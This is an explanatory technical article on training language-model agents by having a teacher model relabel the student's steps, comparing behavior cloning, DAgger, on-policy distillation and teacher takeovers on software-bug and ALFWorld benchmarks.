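# Relabeling the Steps of AI Agents with a Stronger or Better-Informed Teacher Model

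## Why an agent that leaves its reference trajectory has no label to learn from

Relabeling is a way of training AI agents. The agent being trained, called the student, attempts a task on its own. A second model, the teacher, then supplies the action the student should have taken at the points it reached, and the student trains on those actions instead of its own. The teacher may be a stronger model, or it may be no stronger than the student but better informed, for instance because it can see the answer to the task. Researchers mostly test the method on small open models, so their scores are useful for comparing training methods but do not show what the best agents can do.

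An obvious way to train an agent is to have it copy recordings of successful runs. Sooner or later the agent does something that is not in the recordings, and from then on the recordings contain no example of what to do next. Relabeling is meant to supply the missing examples.

### The agent and its recorded examples

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a short reason and an action, such as a shell command, a click on a web page or a move in a text game. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, which is added to the text the model reads on the next turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the agent's state as the task together with all earlier actions and observations. Two runs can therefore leave a kitchen in the same condition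 and still put the agent in different states, because their histories differ.

The kitchen comes from ALFWorld, a game introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020) that turns household chores into text. The agent reads that it is in the middle of a room, along with a list of the furniture around it, and answers with commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands, including "go to", "take", "put", "open" and "heat". *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) uses as its example the task of heating the mug and putting it in the cabinet. The agent has 30 steps. A good run might go to the countertop, take the mug, carry it to the microwave, heat it, walk to the cabinet, open the door and put the mug inside.

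A reference trajectory is a recorded successful run that the student is supposed to imitate. Usually the teacher, called the "expert" in older literature, produces it. Behavior cloning is supervised training on only these runs. Each run becomes a list of pairs, each containing a state s and the action a that the teacher took in it. Training minimizes −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the student gives to a in s. For a language model, this is ordinary next-token training on the teacher's text.

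Cloning a teacher's successful runs works fairly well. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 684 successful runs of a 30-billion-parameter teacher, which raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, from 11.2% to 22.9%. But the training pairs contain only states that the teacher reached.

### Errors and different valid routes

Suppose the student picks up a bowl instead of the mug and shuts it in the microwave. Choudhury and Sodhi use a similar mistake to explain why correcting an agent is often harder than doing the task oneself, because the wrong object must come out before the mug can go in. The reference trajectory doesn't include removing a bowl, because the teacher never put one in. The student is in an off-reference state, one that no reference trajectory contains.

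The action the student needs, taking the bowl out, is nowhere in the data, and no action from the reference run can replace it. At the same step number, the reference run has already heated the mug, and its remaining actions only put the mug in the cabinet. The student's mug is still cold on the countertop, so copying those actions would teach the student to put away a mug it isn't holding. In the most similar reference state, the agent stands at an empty microwave with the mug in its hand, and the recorded action is to heat the mug. The student can't do that because it isn't holding a mug.

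An agent can also leave the reference without making a mistake. Suppose the task accepts either of two mugs, and the student goes to the one on the shelf while the reference action is to take the one on the countertop. Scoring the student against that action would count its choice as a mistake, and training on the score would make it less likely to take an action that was as good as the teacher's. The student needs an example of how to continue from the shelf rather than a correction. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that this also happens with software agents. An agent that makes no outright mistake but approaches a bug differently ends up with a history quite unlike the expert's.

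The reference trajectory alone is not enough to tell an error from a different valid route. In ALFWorld, a program can read the full state of the household and compute the shortest route to the goal from anywhere. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang et al., 2026) counts an action as a mistake if it lengthens the shortest remaining route or makes the task impossible. By this definition, putting the bowl in the microwave is a mistake because it lengthens the route, but going for a second mug that is equally close is not. This test can still flag a valid route if one of its actions takes the agent farther from the goal, and most environments have no program that could run the test.

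He and colleagues applied the test to three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, on 140 ALFWorld tasks. Of the failed runs, 59% contained at least one such mistake. The first one came at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30, and the models then ran for another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

He and colleagues replayed the smallest model's 72 failed runs that contained a mistake. When they left the mistake alone, 8% of the replays succeeded, compared with 59% when they corrected the first mistake. When they kept the mistake but forced the right action on the next two turns, 58% succeeded. So in most of these runs the task could still be completed after the mistake, and the model was missing a couple of correct actions. These were stock models, not models trained to clone ALFWorld runs, so the results describe how agents fail in general and don't measure how much of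 the failure cloning causes.

### How much an early error can cost

In most supervised learning, a model's predictions do not affect its later inputs. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. An agent's action, however, helps determine its next state, so an error changes the inputs for all later decisions. The resulting difference between the states seen in training and the states the student reaches when it acts is called covariate shift. Because of it, a student can have a low error rate on the teacher's states and a much higher one on its own.

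A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Let H be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the probability that the student errs at any given step as long as it is still on the teacher's states. Each step that goes wrong costs 1. Now assume the worst, that after its first error the student never finds its way back. An error at step t then spoils the H − t steps that follow. The chance that the first error falls on step t is at most ε, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

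ε × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = ε × H(H − 1)/2.

With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 1,225 × 0.01 = 12.25 steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected total would be Hε = 0.5 steps. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises that total to 1 and the bound to 49.5, because the bound grows with the square of the run's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives nearly the same argument for the bound, but it also counts the erring step as lost and uses the exact probability that the first error comes at step t, ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). With that probability, about 60% of 50-step runs contain no error, and the expected loss after the first error is 10.5 steps instead of 12.25.

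*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound as H²ε, which is 25 steps here. The larger figure allows for errors concentrated at the start. A student that errs on its first step in half its runs, and makes no other errors, also has an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps. If it never recovers from that first error, it loses 25 steps per run on average.

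All of these are worst cases, in which one error ruins everything after it. In the kitchen example, the error with the bowl adds just a few steps for an agent that knows what to do. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) accepts the quadratic bound but notes that practitioners often find behavior cloning effective, and that plain cloning does well on the benchmarks then in common use.

Theory also gives a reason to expect less damage. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s), which language-model training already uses. The paper proves that for a given number of recorded runs, the student's shortfall can grow in proportion to H rather than H². Under the same conditions, having the teacher label the student's own states is not guaranteed to improve on cloning.

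Those conditions require that the teacher always take the same action in the same state, that the student be able to represent the teacher exactly, and that the same parameters serve every step. Language-model agents meet the last condition, but the first two are doubtful because a language-model teacher samples its actions and a small student may be unable to reproduce a large teacher. For teachers that act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though it can be avoided where mistakes are easy to repair. They also expect that querying the teacher during training has real benefits in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them. One therefore has to measure whether cloned language-model agents drift away from their teachers.

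### Measuring the drift in software agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues did so for agents that fix bugs in code, in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (December 2025). The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained by behavior cloning on Claude's runs. The researchers picked 10 tasks at random and collected 50 runs from each model, using a sampling temperature of 0.1 so that a model's runs varied only a little.

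They then needed a way to measure the distance between histories, which are long texts. At every turn they ran the history so far through a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each turn they fitted one Gaussian distribution to groups of 10 student embeddings and another to groups of 10 teacher embeddings. They compared the two distributions using the Fréchet distance, which is zero when they are identical and grows as their centers or spreads move apart.

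The distance fell slightly over about the first ten turns, rose steeply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more steadily. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, followed a similar curve.

Runs spread out over time even when a single model produces all of them, so a growing distance between student and teacher would prove little by itself. As a control, Lauffer and colleagues split the teacher's own runs at random and measured the distance between the parts in the same way. That distance stayed very low throughout, so the growth must come from the difference between student and teacher. They also note that the 7B and 32B students drifted from the teacher by about the same amount.

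Ten tasks is a small sample, and a Gaussian fitted to 10 points in 4,096 dimensions is a crude estimate, although the control had the same weakness and its distance still stayed low. A more serious limit is that the distance does not distinguish errors from valid alternatives. A student moves away from the teacher's histories when it makes errors, but also when it fixes the bug another way or merely writes its reasons in a different style. The experiment shows that cloned students spend the later part of a run in states their training data did not cover, but not how often this makes them fail.

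Li and colleagues let a 4B student act on 100 software tasks and measured how far its next-token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in the states the student had reached. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in cloning, but further training on teacher runs raised it again to about 0.126. Repeated errors seem to make the divergence worse. In *SOD* (2026), a study of small agents that call external tools, it accelerates with successive failed calls.

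A teacher is the natural source of the missing labels. In an algorithm called DAgger, Ross and colleagues had the teacher name an action in every state the student visits. Lauffer and colleagues let the teacher take over a run partway through, and Choudhury and Sodhi also gave it privileged information, meaning facts the student will not have when deployed, such as where the mug is. Whether such labels help depends on whether the teacher is reliable in states it would not have reached itself, and on whether the student can imitate choices that may rest on information it lacks. It is also unclear in what sense a student trained on these labels can surpass its teacher.

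## Teacher labels at every step the student reaches

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is much older than language-model agents. Ross and colleagues developed it for controllers that steer a kart or play a platform game.

### How DAgger works

DAgger runs in rounds:

1. In the first round the teacher acts alone, and the student trains on the teacher's runs. This is ordinary behavior cloning.
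2. In later rounds the teacher and the student share control. At each step the teacher picks the action with probability β, and otherwise the student picks it.
3. The teacher names the action it would take in every state of these runs, including the states where the student was acting.
4. The new pairs of state and label join the pairs from all earlier rounds, and a new student trains on the whole collection.
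5. β goes down and the next round begins. After the last round, the researchers keep the student that does best in a validation test.

Suppose the student shuts the bowl in the microwave again. The run continues, so the data now include a state with the bowl in the microwave, and the teacher labels that state with the action of taking the bowl out. The mistake remains in the history, but the student is never trained to repeat it.

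The teacher shares control because early students perform poorly and reach states that a better student never would, so labels for those states are mostly wasted. But if the teacher acts too often, the runs don't include the student's real mistakes. Ross and colleagues found that letting the student act alone from the second round on often works best. In Super Mario Bros., however, halving β (the teacher's share of control) each round did slightly better. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario traveled 3,030 units on average, compared with 2,980 when the student acted alone from the second round on, possibly because early students left Mario stuck in one place and filled the data with near-copies of the same state.

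In both games, the cloned controller failed in situations that the teacher's demonstrations did not cover. In the kart game, adding more laps driven by a human did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and the controller did not learn from them how to recover from its own mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, the cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle without jumping. The teacher always jumped from farther back, so its runs contained no example of getting unstuck. The Mario teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the student saw only features of the image, so the labels already drew on privileged information.

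### What the guarantee requires

Behavior cloning has a quadratic worst case because one error can ruin the rest of the run. DAgger's guarantee makes the cost of an error explicit. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the teacher acts from then on. This quantity measures recoverability: the smaller u is, the easier it is to recover from an error. Let ε now be the fraction of steps on which the student disagrees with the teacher in the states the student itself reaches. Over a run of H steps, the student's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

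u × H × ε.

The proof starts with a run in which the student takes all H steps. The teacher then takes over the last step, then the last two, and so on until it takes all of them. Each change replaces one student action with a teacher action, and the teacher takes every later step either way. The cost changes only if the two actions differ, and then by at most u. There are H changes, and the student and teacher disagree on a fraction ε of them on average, which gives the bound.

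In the kitchen, shutting the bowl in the microwave might add four steps: the wasted action, opening the door, taking the bowl out and putting it down. With u = 4, 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2 steps. But a software agent might do something it cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file it needs or submitting an unfinished patch and ending the run. Even a perfect teacher could not complete the task after that, so u can be as large as the number of steps left. With u = 50, the bound is 25 steps, the same as the H²ε bound for cloning, so it guarantees no improvement over cloning. Labels on the student's own states can still teach it to avoid such actions.

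The guarantee also assumes that the teacher can answer in any state the student reaches. A language model will always produce an answer, but the answer may be bad. If the teacher cannot recover from a bad state, errors do more damage and u is larger.

The student must also have a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, and collecting labels does not ensure this. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × H, at least one student comes within a constant of the bound. Here ε is the error rate of the best single student on the states from all rounds combined. If no student of that size can imitate the teacher in those states, or if the teacher's choices depend on facts the student cannot see, ε stays high however many labels the teacher gives.

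The proof also requires the teacher's share of control, averaged over the rounds, to shrink toward zero, so that the data end up describing the student's own states. In addition, the training loss must be strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The simple linear controllers in the game experiments meet this condition, but large neural networks do not. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) treat the theory as a reason to supervise the student's own states, but leave open whether the teacher is reliable in those states and whether the student can learn from it.

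### DAgger for software agents

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to agents that fix bugs in code. They treat a whole turn, in which the model writes its reasoning and calls a tool, as one action. On every turn, the teacher reads the history so far and writes the turn it would take. The environment then carries out either the teacher's turn or one from the student, chosen at random. Either way, the teacher's turn becomes the label.

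The student trains with cross-entropy on the teacher's turn, the same −log π(a | s) loss as in behavior cloning. The history s may contain the student's own bad turns, but the loss covers only the teacher's tokens.

This version departs from DAgger in ways that the guarantee doesn't cover, so the case for it depends on the test results. Li and colleagues ran five rounds, in which the teacher's share of the turns was 100%, 80%, 60%, 60% and 60%, never near zero. At 60%, the student has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of taking the next five turns in a row. It therefore rarely got far into trouble before the teacher stepped in, and many of the states it would reach alone probably never came up. Each round also trained on fresh runs from 512 tasks instead of the whole collection, and the researchers dropped runs that did not end in a valid patch.

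Li and colleagues also tried a takeover variant, modeled on an older algorithm called AggreVaTe. The student acts alone for up to 40 turns, and the teacher finishes the run. The researchers chose the number of student turns at random, favoring larger numbers as training progressed. The labels still cover every turn, including the student's.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized for coding. The students trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs with tests. Li and colleagues evaluated them on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks and on the 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would build. The table gives the percentage of tasks each student solved.

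| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 4B | SWE-bench Verified, 8B | SWE-Gym holdout, 4B | SWE-Gym holdout, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 | 5 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 | 8 | 4 |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 | 15 | 12 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 | 16 | 16 |
| Relabeling, takeover variant | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16 | 17 |
| Relabeling, turn-level mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 | 17 | 19 |

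On-policy distillation, the strongest rival method, has the teacher score the student's own tokens instead of writing new ones. Turn-level relabeling beat it by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger, or 18 and 17 more bugs fixed out of 466. If the scores came from independent samples of tasks, each difference would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so neither gap would be convincing alone. But all the students faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, and the similar gap at both sizes adds some support. On the SWE-Gym holdout, one point is a single task, so gaps of one to three points mean little.

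The lead over behavior cloning is larger, at 4.4 and 6.4 points, but cloning trained on only 684 successful runs, while relabeling collected up to 2,560 runs before the researchers dropped any. They also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, using the 4B student and 100 of the SWE-bench tasks. Cloning peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%, while relabeling climbed to 26%. This supports the idea that adding more teacher runs alone stops helping, although 100 tasks is again a small test.

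### Divergence and failures

Divergence measured on the student's own states fits this account. After the initial drop, both forms of relabeling stayed near 0.10, about 20% below the 0.126 that cloning later rose to. On-policy distillation was still near 0.126 after roughly 3,000 training samples, even though it trains on this same quantity.

Li and colleagues attribute the slow start to weak early students, whose runs often fail before they contain anything useful. At that stage, the student trained with relabeling solved 20% of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, and the one trained with on-policy distillation solved 13%. But relabeling had a head start because its first round consisted entirely of teacher turns, which made that round a form of cloning, while on-policy distillation had to begin with runs from the untrained student.

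The untrained 4B model submitted a patch on only 52% of tasks. Cloning, on-policy distillation and both forms of relabeling all raised that to more than 97%, so these methods differ mainly in the quality of their patches. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the main cause of each failed run. Among submitted patches that failed, syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3% after cloning, 17.6% after on-policy distillation and 15.9% after turn-level relabeling. The takeover variant had the smallest share of patches to the wrong file, 15.7% compared with 19.7% for turn-level mixing. This may be because longer stretches of teacher action better show the student how to find the right place in the code.

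Li and colleagues also point to repetitive loops, which made up 44.3% of the runs without a submission after on-policy distillation and 22.7% after turn-level relabeling. These percentages are weak evidence because only about 7 and 10 of the 466 runs, respectively, ended without a submission.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is training in which the student writes a run and the teacher scores each token the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an account the AI company published in October 2025, cites DAgger as an inspiration, and Li and colleagues based their comparison on it. In its basic form the method has three steps:

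1. The student attempts the task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt in a single pass and computes the probability q that it would have given each of the student's tokens after the same preceding text.
3. Each token receives the score log q − log π, where π is the student's own probability for it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Averaged over the tokens the student might write in a state s, the score is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

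Σₐ π(a | s) × log [π(a | s) / q(a | s)],

which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The word "reverse" refers to the weights in this sum, which are the student's probabilities. Cross-entropy on teacher labels minimizes the forward divergence, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights.

Thinking Machines Lab compares the method to a chess program that grades each of a player's moves from blunder to brilliant. In one of the company's examples, a 4B student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores are lowest at the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from what the student has written. The scores show where the reasoning went wrong but don't supply a better continuation, as relabeling would.

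Li and colleagues compare the methods by where the states come from, where the actions come from and how much weight each action gets in training:

| Method | States | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Teacher's runs | Teacher | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's runs | Student | How much better the result was than expected |
| On-policy distillation | Student's runs | Student | log q − log π |
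| Relabeling | Runs mixing student and teacher turns | Teacher | 1 |

Relabeling and on-policy distillation therefore differ in both states and actions. Li and colleagues' results do not show how much each difference contributes. Their takeover variant also used teacher actions but beat on-policy distillation by only 1.1 points with each student, so much of the advantage of turn-level relabeling may come from how it mixes the turns. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) separates the two differences by mixing teacher turns into the runs while still training by on-policy distillation. One reason to mix in teacher turns is that the teacher gives the student's tokens lower and lower probabilities as a run goes on, which *TCOD* (2026) treats as a sign that the teacher's scores late in a run are unreliable.

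Scoring takes less compute than relabeling because the teacher only reads the student's text, rather than writing a full turn for every state. But scoring requires the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models, while relabeling needs only the teacher's text.

### An action the student rarely picks

Suppose the student is at the microwave with the bowl inside, and the next token is either "take", which is right, or "heat", which is wrong. The student gives "take" a 2% chance and the teacher gives it 90%. A method that scores only the student's sampled tokens will score "take" about once in 50 visits to this state, and there is a 36% chance that it won't score "take" at all in those 50 visits. If relabeling always uses the teacher's most likely action, the label is "take" on all 50 visits.

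On-policy distillation still learns something on the other visits, because it makes "heat" less likely. If "take" were the only other option, it would become more likely, but there are usually more. Song and Zheng explain that making one token less likely raises the logits of the others (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) in proportion to the student's current probabilities. If the student gives "examine" a 28% chance and "take" a 2% chance, the logit of "examine" rises 14 times as much, even if "examine" is also wrong.

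In the two-option case, relabeling has a large advantage over on-policy distillation only while the student rarely picks the right action, "take". When the student picks it on one visit in 50, a label raises its logit by 0.98, in units of the learning rate. On-policy distillation raises the logit by 3.73 on the visit when the student picks "take" and by 0.05 on each of the others. That averages 0.12, so the label's effect is about eight times as large. Once the student gives "take" a 50% chance, a label raises the logit by 0.50 and on-policy distillation raises it by 0.55 on average.

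Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that supervised training can introduce new tokens, while methods based on reverse divergence work within what the student already does. It therefore generally starts with supervised training on teacher text and then runs on-policy distillation.

### Scoring one token or the whole vocabulary

The teacher can also score every token the student might have written, not just the one it wrote, which is called full-distribution scoring. In the kitchen example, this would raise "take" by 0.12 on every visit instead of by a large amount on rare visits. The average is the same because the student's probabilities still set the weights, but the result no longer depends on which token the student draws. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared the two methods on a 4B model whose teacher was the same model with access to the solution. Full-distribution scoring reached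 84.1% and 60.0% on two benchmarks, compared with 82.1% and 57.3% for sampled-token scoring.

Scoring the full vocabulary takes much more memory, because it can have over 100,000 tokens, so a common compromise is to score only a few. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the 16 tokens the student ranks highest. This brings back the problem of rare actions in a stricter form, because training never directly raises the probability of a token outside the 16, however strongly the teacher favors it. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this with something close to a label. Where the sampled token's score is zero or negative, the student trains toward the teacher's most probable tokens instead.

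### Where developers use on-policy distillation

The Qwen team was an early user of on-policy distillation. According to the team's report, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, the method brought an 8B model to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours.

In 2026 several developers reported using the method to combine specialist models into one. They train separate models for areas such as mathematics or coding, and a single student then learns from whichever specialist fits the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student with more than ten teachers, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) one with twelve, *Motif 3* (2026) one with seven and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) one with two. NVIDIA's teachers in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include one for software engineering and one for search. DeepSeek,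 Solar and Beam score the full vocabulary. DeepSeek says it does this because scores on sampled tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. Motif scores only the sampled tokens.

This is strong evidence that on-policy distillation works at scale, but the task is easier than correcting a weak agent. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that most earlier studies train their specialists by reinforcement learning from a shared starting model, which tends to keep them close to the student. The student therefore usually has some chance of picking the right action already. The paper finds that several standard recommendations fail when the specialists have moved farther from the student. NVIDIA also gave its student some supervised training on office tasks before distillation, to pass on a stronger model's way of working.

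### One labeled turn or several

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compared teacher-written actions with on-policy distillation in ALFWorld. The student was a half-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate teacher runs. For relabeling, the researchers picked a random point in each student run, let the teacher act for three turns and trained the student on those turns. The retrained student solved 82.7% of tasks in familiar households and 77.2% in new ones. On-policy distillation peaked at 73.0% and 72.9%, barely better than the student's 69.8% and 71.5% before either method, and used about 15 times as much computing time. Relabeling also used some extra teacher demonstrations, and the student was very small, so the gap may be narrower in other settings.

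The same researchers tested whether one teacher turn is enough. On command-line tasks, three turns scored 7.8 points higher than one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 15. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, the gain was only half a point, but the interval excluded zero. In ALFWorld, five turns scored 2.8 points higher than one, with an interval that included zero.

A likely reason is that recovery often takes more than one action. For example, the agent has to take the bowl out of the microwave and then fetch the mug. In DAgger, the agent may never take the first action the teacher labels, because the run continues with whatever the student did. If the student leaves the bowl in the microwave, the next label is again to take it out, and the data contain no example of the step after that until the student or the teacher removes the bowl.

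## Teacher takeovers and single corrections, checked by the outcome

Unit tests show whether a finished patch fixes a bug, and an answer key shows whether a final answer is right, but neither applies to a single step. For example, when the teacher's label is to take the bowl out of the microwave, the mug is still cold, so there is nothing to test yet. In DAgger, the environment may not carry out the labeled action at all.

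*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses only untested labels of this kind. After the student finishes its run, the teacher writes one step for each state in it. No label appears in another's history, so the teacher can write them all in parallel without running the environment. However, this process doesn't filter wrong labels out of the training data.

Checking a label requires a full run, in which the environment carries out the action and either the teacher or the student continues to the end. When the teacher writes less of the run, the data stay closer to what the student will do alone, but the outcome depends more on the student and less on the label.

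### The teacher finishes the run

Lauffer and colleagues give the teacher the most to do. Their procedure for a software bug has five steps:

1. They pick a turn at random from the first 30 or so.
2. The student works on the bug alone until that turn. If it submits a patch earlier, they discard the run.
3. The teacher takes over. It reads the student's history, reformatted to match its own prompts, and nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
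4. The teacher finishes the run, and the researchers keep it only if the patch passes all the unit tests.
5. The student trains on the teacher's turns. Its own turns remain in the history but don't count toward the loss.

Li and colleagues' takeover variant, by contrast, also labels the student's turns and requires only a valid patch. Lauffer also points out that a takeover uses less computation, because the teacher processes the history only once instead of again for each separate step it labels.

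One run in the training data concerns a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The program failed to handle a list of files to ignore. The 32B student spent 29 turns looking for the cause, mostly by reading the same three files in 50-line pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then took over. It wrote a short script that reproduced the error, found that the code accepted text but not a list, and changed the code in two places. After more testing and editing, it submitted a patch that fixed the bug.

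Lauffer and colleagues used Claude as the teacher for the 32B student and, to save money, an open 32B model for the 7B student. After being trained to imitate 2,000 Claude runs, the 32B student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on another 3,000 full Claude runs raised this to 36.0%. A mix of 961 takeovers and 961 full runs raised it to 39.0%, and 961 takeovers with 2,000 full runs raised it to 40.0%.

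The student trained on the even mix solved 23 more of the 500 bugs (4.6 points) than the one trained on 2,000 full runs alone. That gap is only slightly larger than those in Li and colleagues' test, so the same caution about sample size applies. The result is supported by a similar gain with the 7B student, where takeovers improved on cloning by 14% in relative terms, compared with 13% for the 32B student.

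Takeovers alone did worse than the mix. A likely reason is that the student wrote most of the opening turns itself and doesn't train on them, so it gets few examples of how to begin a task.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether late takeovers are more useful than early ones. They trained the 32B student separately on 372 takeovers from each of three ranges of turns, together with 372 full runs. The student solved 31% of the bugs when the teacher had taken over by turn 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. This order fits their finding that students drift further from the teacher as a run goes on. But the highest and lowest results differ by eight bugs, and the student solved 31.2% before any of this training.

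### Runs that pass but teach bad habits

Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on runs the students had made entirely by themselves, again keeping only those that passed the tests. The 7B student barely changed, and the 32B student became much worse.

Every run ended in a working patch, but supervised training teaches the model to copy every turn, whether or not it contributed to the patch. If an agent reads files 20 times for no reason and then fixes the bug, the data contain 20 examples of pointless reading.

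The teacher's turns can have the same fault. In the yamllint run, the student was partway through reading one file for the third time when Claude took over, and Claude's first two actions were to read the rest of it. The patch passed, so both actions became labels, even though the history already contained their results.

To remove the worst cases, Lauffer and colleagues dropped any run that repeated the same action three times in a row or called a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. This filter removed 8.5% of the runs in the 7B setting and 3.6% in the 32B setting. The table gives the percentage of bugs solved with the filter, without it, and when the student trained on its own turns. SWE-bench Lite is a smaller set of bugs.

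| Training | 32B student, SWE-bench Verified | 7B student, SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial cloning | 31.2 | 13.3 |
| Takeovers, teacher's turns only, with the filter | 40.0 | 17 |
| The same, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8 | 17 |
| The same, but without the filter | 36.4 | 11 |

Without the filter, the 7B student did worse than before training, even though every run in its data had passed the unit tests. Training the 32B student on its own turns eliminated nearly all of the gain.

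The filter keeps loops out of the data, but takeovers don't seem to stop the student from looping. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs, and their percentages imply that about 40 of the 32B student's runs ended in a loop without a patch before this training. That fell to about 29 after training on the best mix of takeovers and full runs, and to about 28 after cloning alone.

### Takeovers of a few turns

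Letting the teacher finish takes a lot of compute, including for runs that fail the tests. The last turns are also the least relevant to the student, because they follow many teacher actions that the student might never take. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore compared short takeovers, kept without any outcome check, with takeovers that run to the end. Negative numbers mean the short takeover did worse.

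| Task | Teacher turns | Difference in points (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 2 | −0.07 (−0.37 to 0.24) | 14% |
| Command line | 3 | −0.59 (−6.16 to 4.97) | 22% |
| ALFWorld | 3 | −3.82 (−7.00 to −0.75) | about 30% |
| ALFWorld | 5 | −1.77 (−4.57 to 0.93) | 22% |

The Wikipedia result is precise, but those runs last at most five turns, so a two-turn takeover often covers much of the rest of the run. The command-line test has only 70 tasks, and its interval includes a loss of six points. In ALFWorld, where a run can last 50 turns, three teacher turns were clearly too few. The number of teacher turns needed therefore depends on the task, and the researchers have no rule for choosing it in advance.

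Short takeovers worked better than collecting more full teacher runs. On command-line tasks, the best student trained only on full teacher runs used about 11,400 of them. A student trained with 760 three-turn takeovers scored 5.4 points higher (interval 0.4 to 10.4), and its total teacher cost was 83% lower, even counting the 1,520 full runs used to prepare the student that made the mistakes.

A second or third teacher turn adds little to the bill because companies charge less for text that is already stored. The teacher reads the student's whole history at the normal price at the start of a takeover, and rereading it on the next turn costs about a tenth as much. Going from one turn to three raised the total teacher cost by 11% on the command line.

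The same paper measured the effect of the outcome check. The researchers let the teacher finish every run, then trained one student on all the takeovers and another on only the successful ones. Keeping only successes changed accuracy by −0.25 points on the Wikipedia questions and +1.21 points in ALFWorld, and both intervals include zero. It shortened the training data but didn't reduce how much text the teacher had to generate, because the discarded takeovers had already been written.

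Calling the teacher only when the student's run had failed cut costs by 30% on the Wikipedia questions and 42% in ALFWorld. It also lowered the student's score on the Wikipedia questions by 0.48 points when the student trained on the whole takeover. Dropping everything after the teacher's third turn recovered 0.34 of those points, although it removed just 1.6% of the training text. The researchers suspect that the longest takeovers come from a teacher that struggled before it succeeded, so its last turns are poor examples that checking the outcome again failed to exclude.

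### Correcting only the first error

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, reduce the teacher's part to single steps. In their method, SCoRe, the student writes nearly the whole run:

1. The student first clones teacher runs on about a fifth of the training tasks.
2. It then attempts new tasks by itself, using web search or short Python programs.
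3. If the final answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole run and finds the earliest error.
4. The teacher writes a replacement for that one step, and the student resumes from there.
5. If the student fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five corrections in all.
6. If the student reaches the right answer, the corrected run becomes training data.

In one of the paper's examples, D is a point on side BC of triangle ABC, with BA = AD = DC and an angle of 22.5° at C. The task is to find the angle at B. The student wrongly calculated that angle CAD is 135°. The teacher replaced this step with one that set CAD to 22.5°, because AD = DC. The student then finished the solution and got the right answer, 45°.

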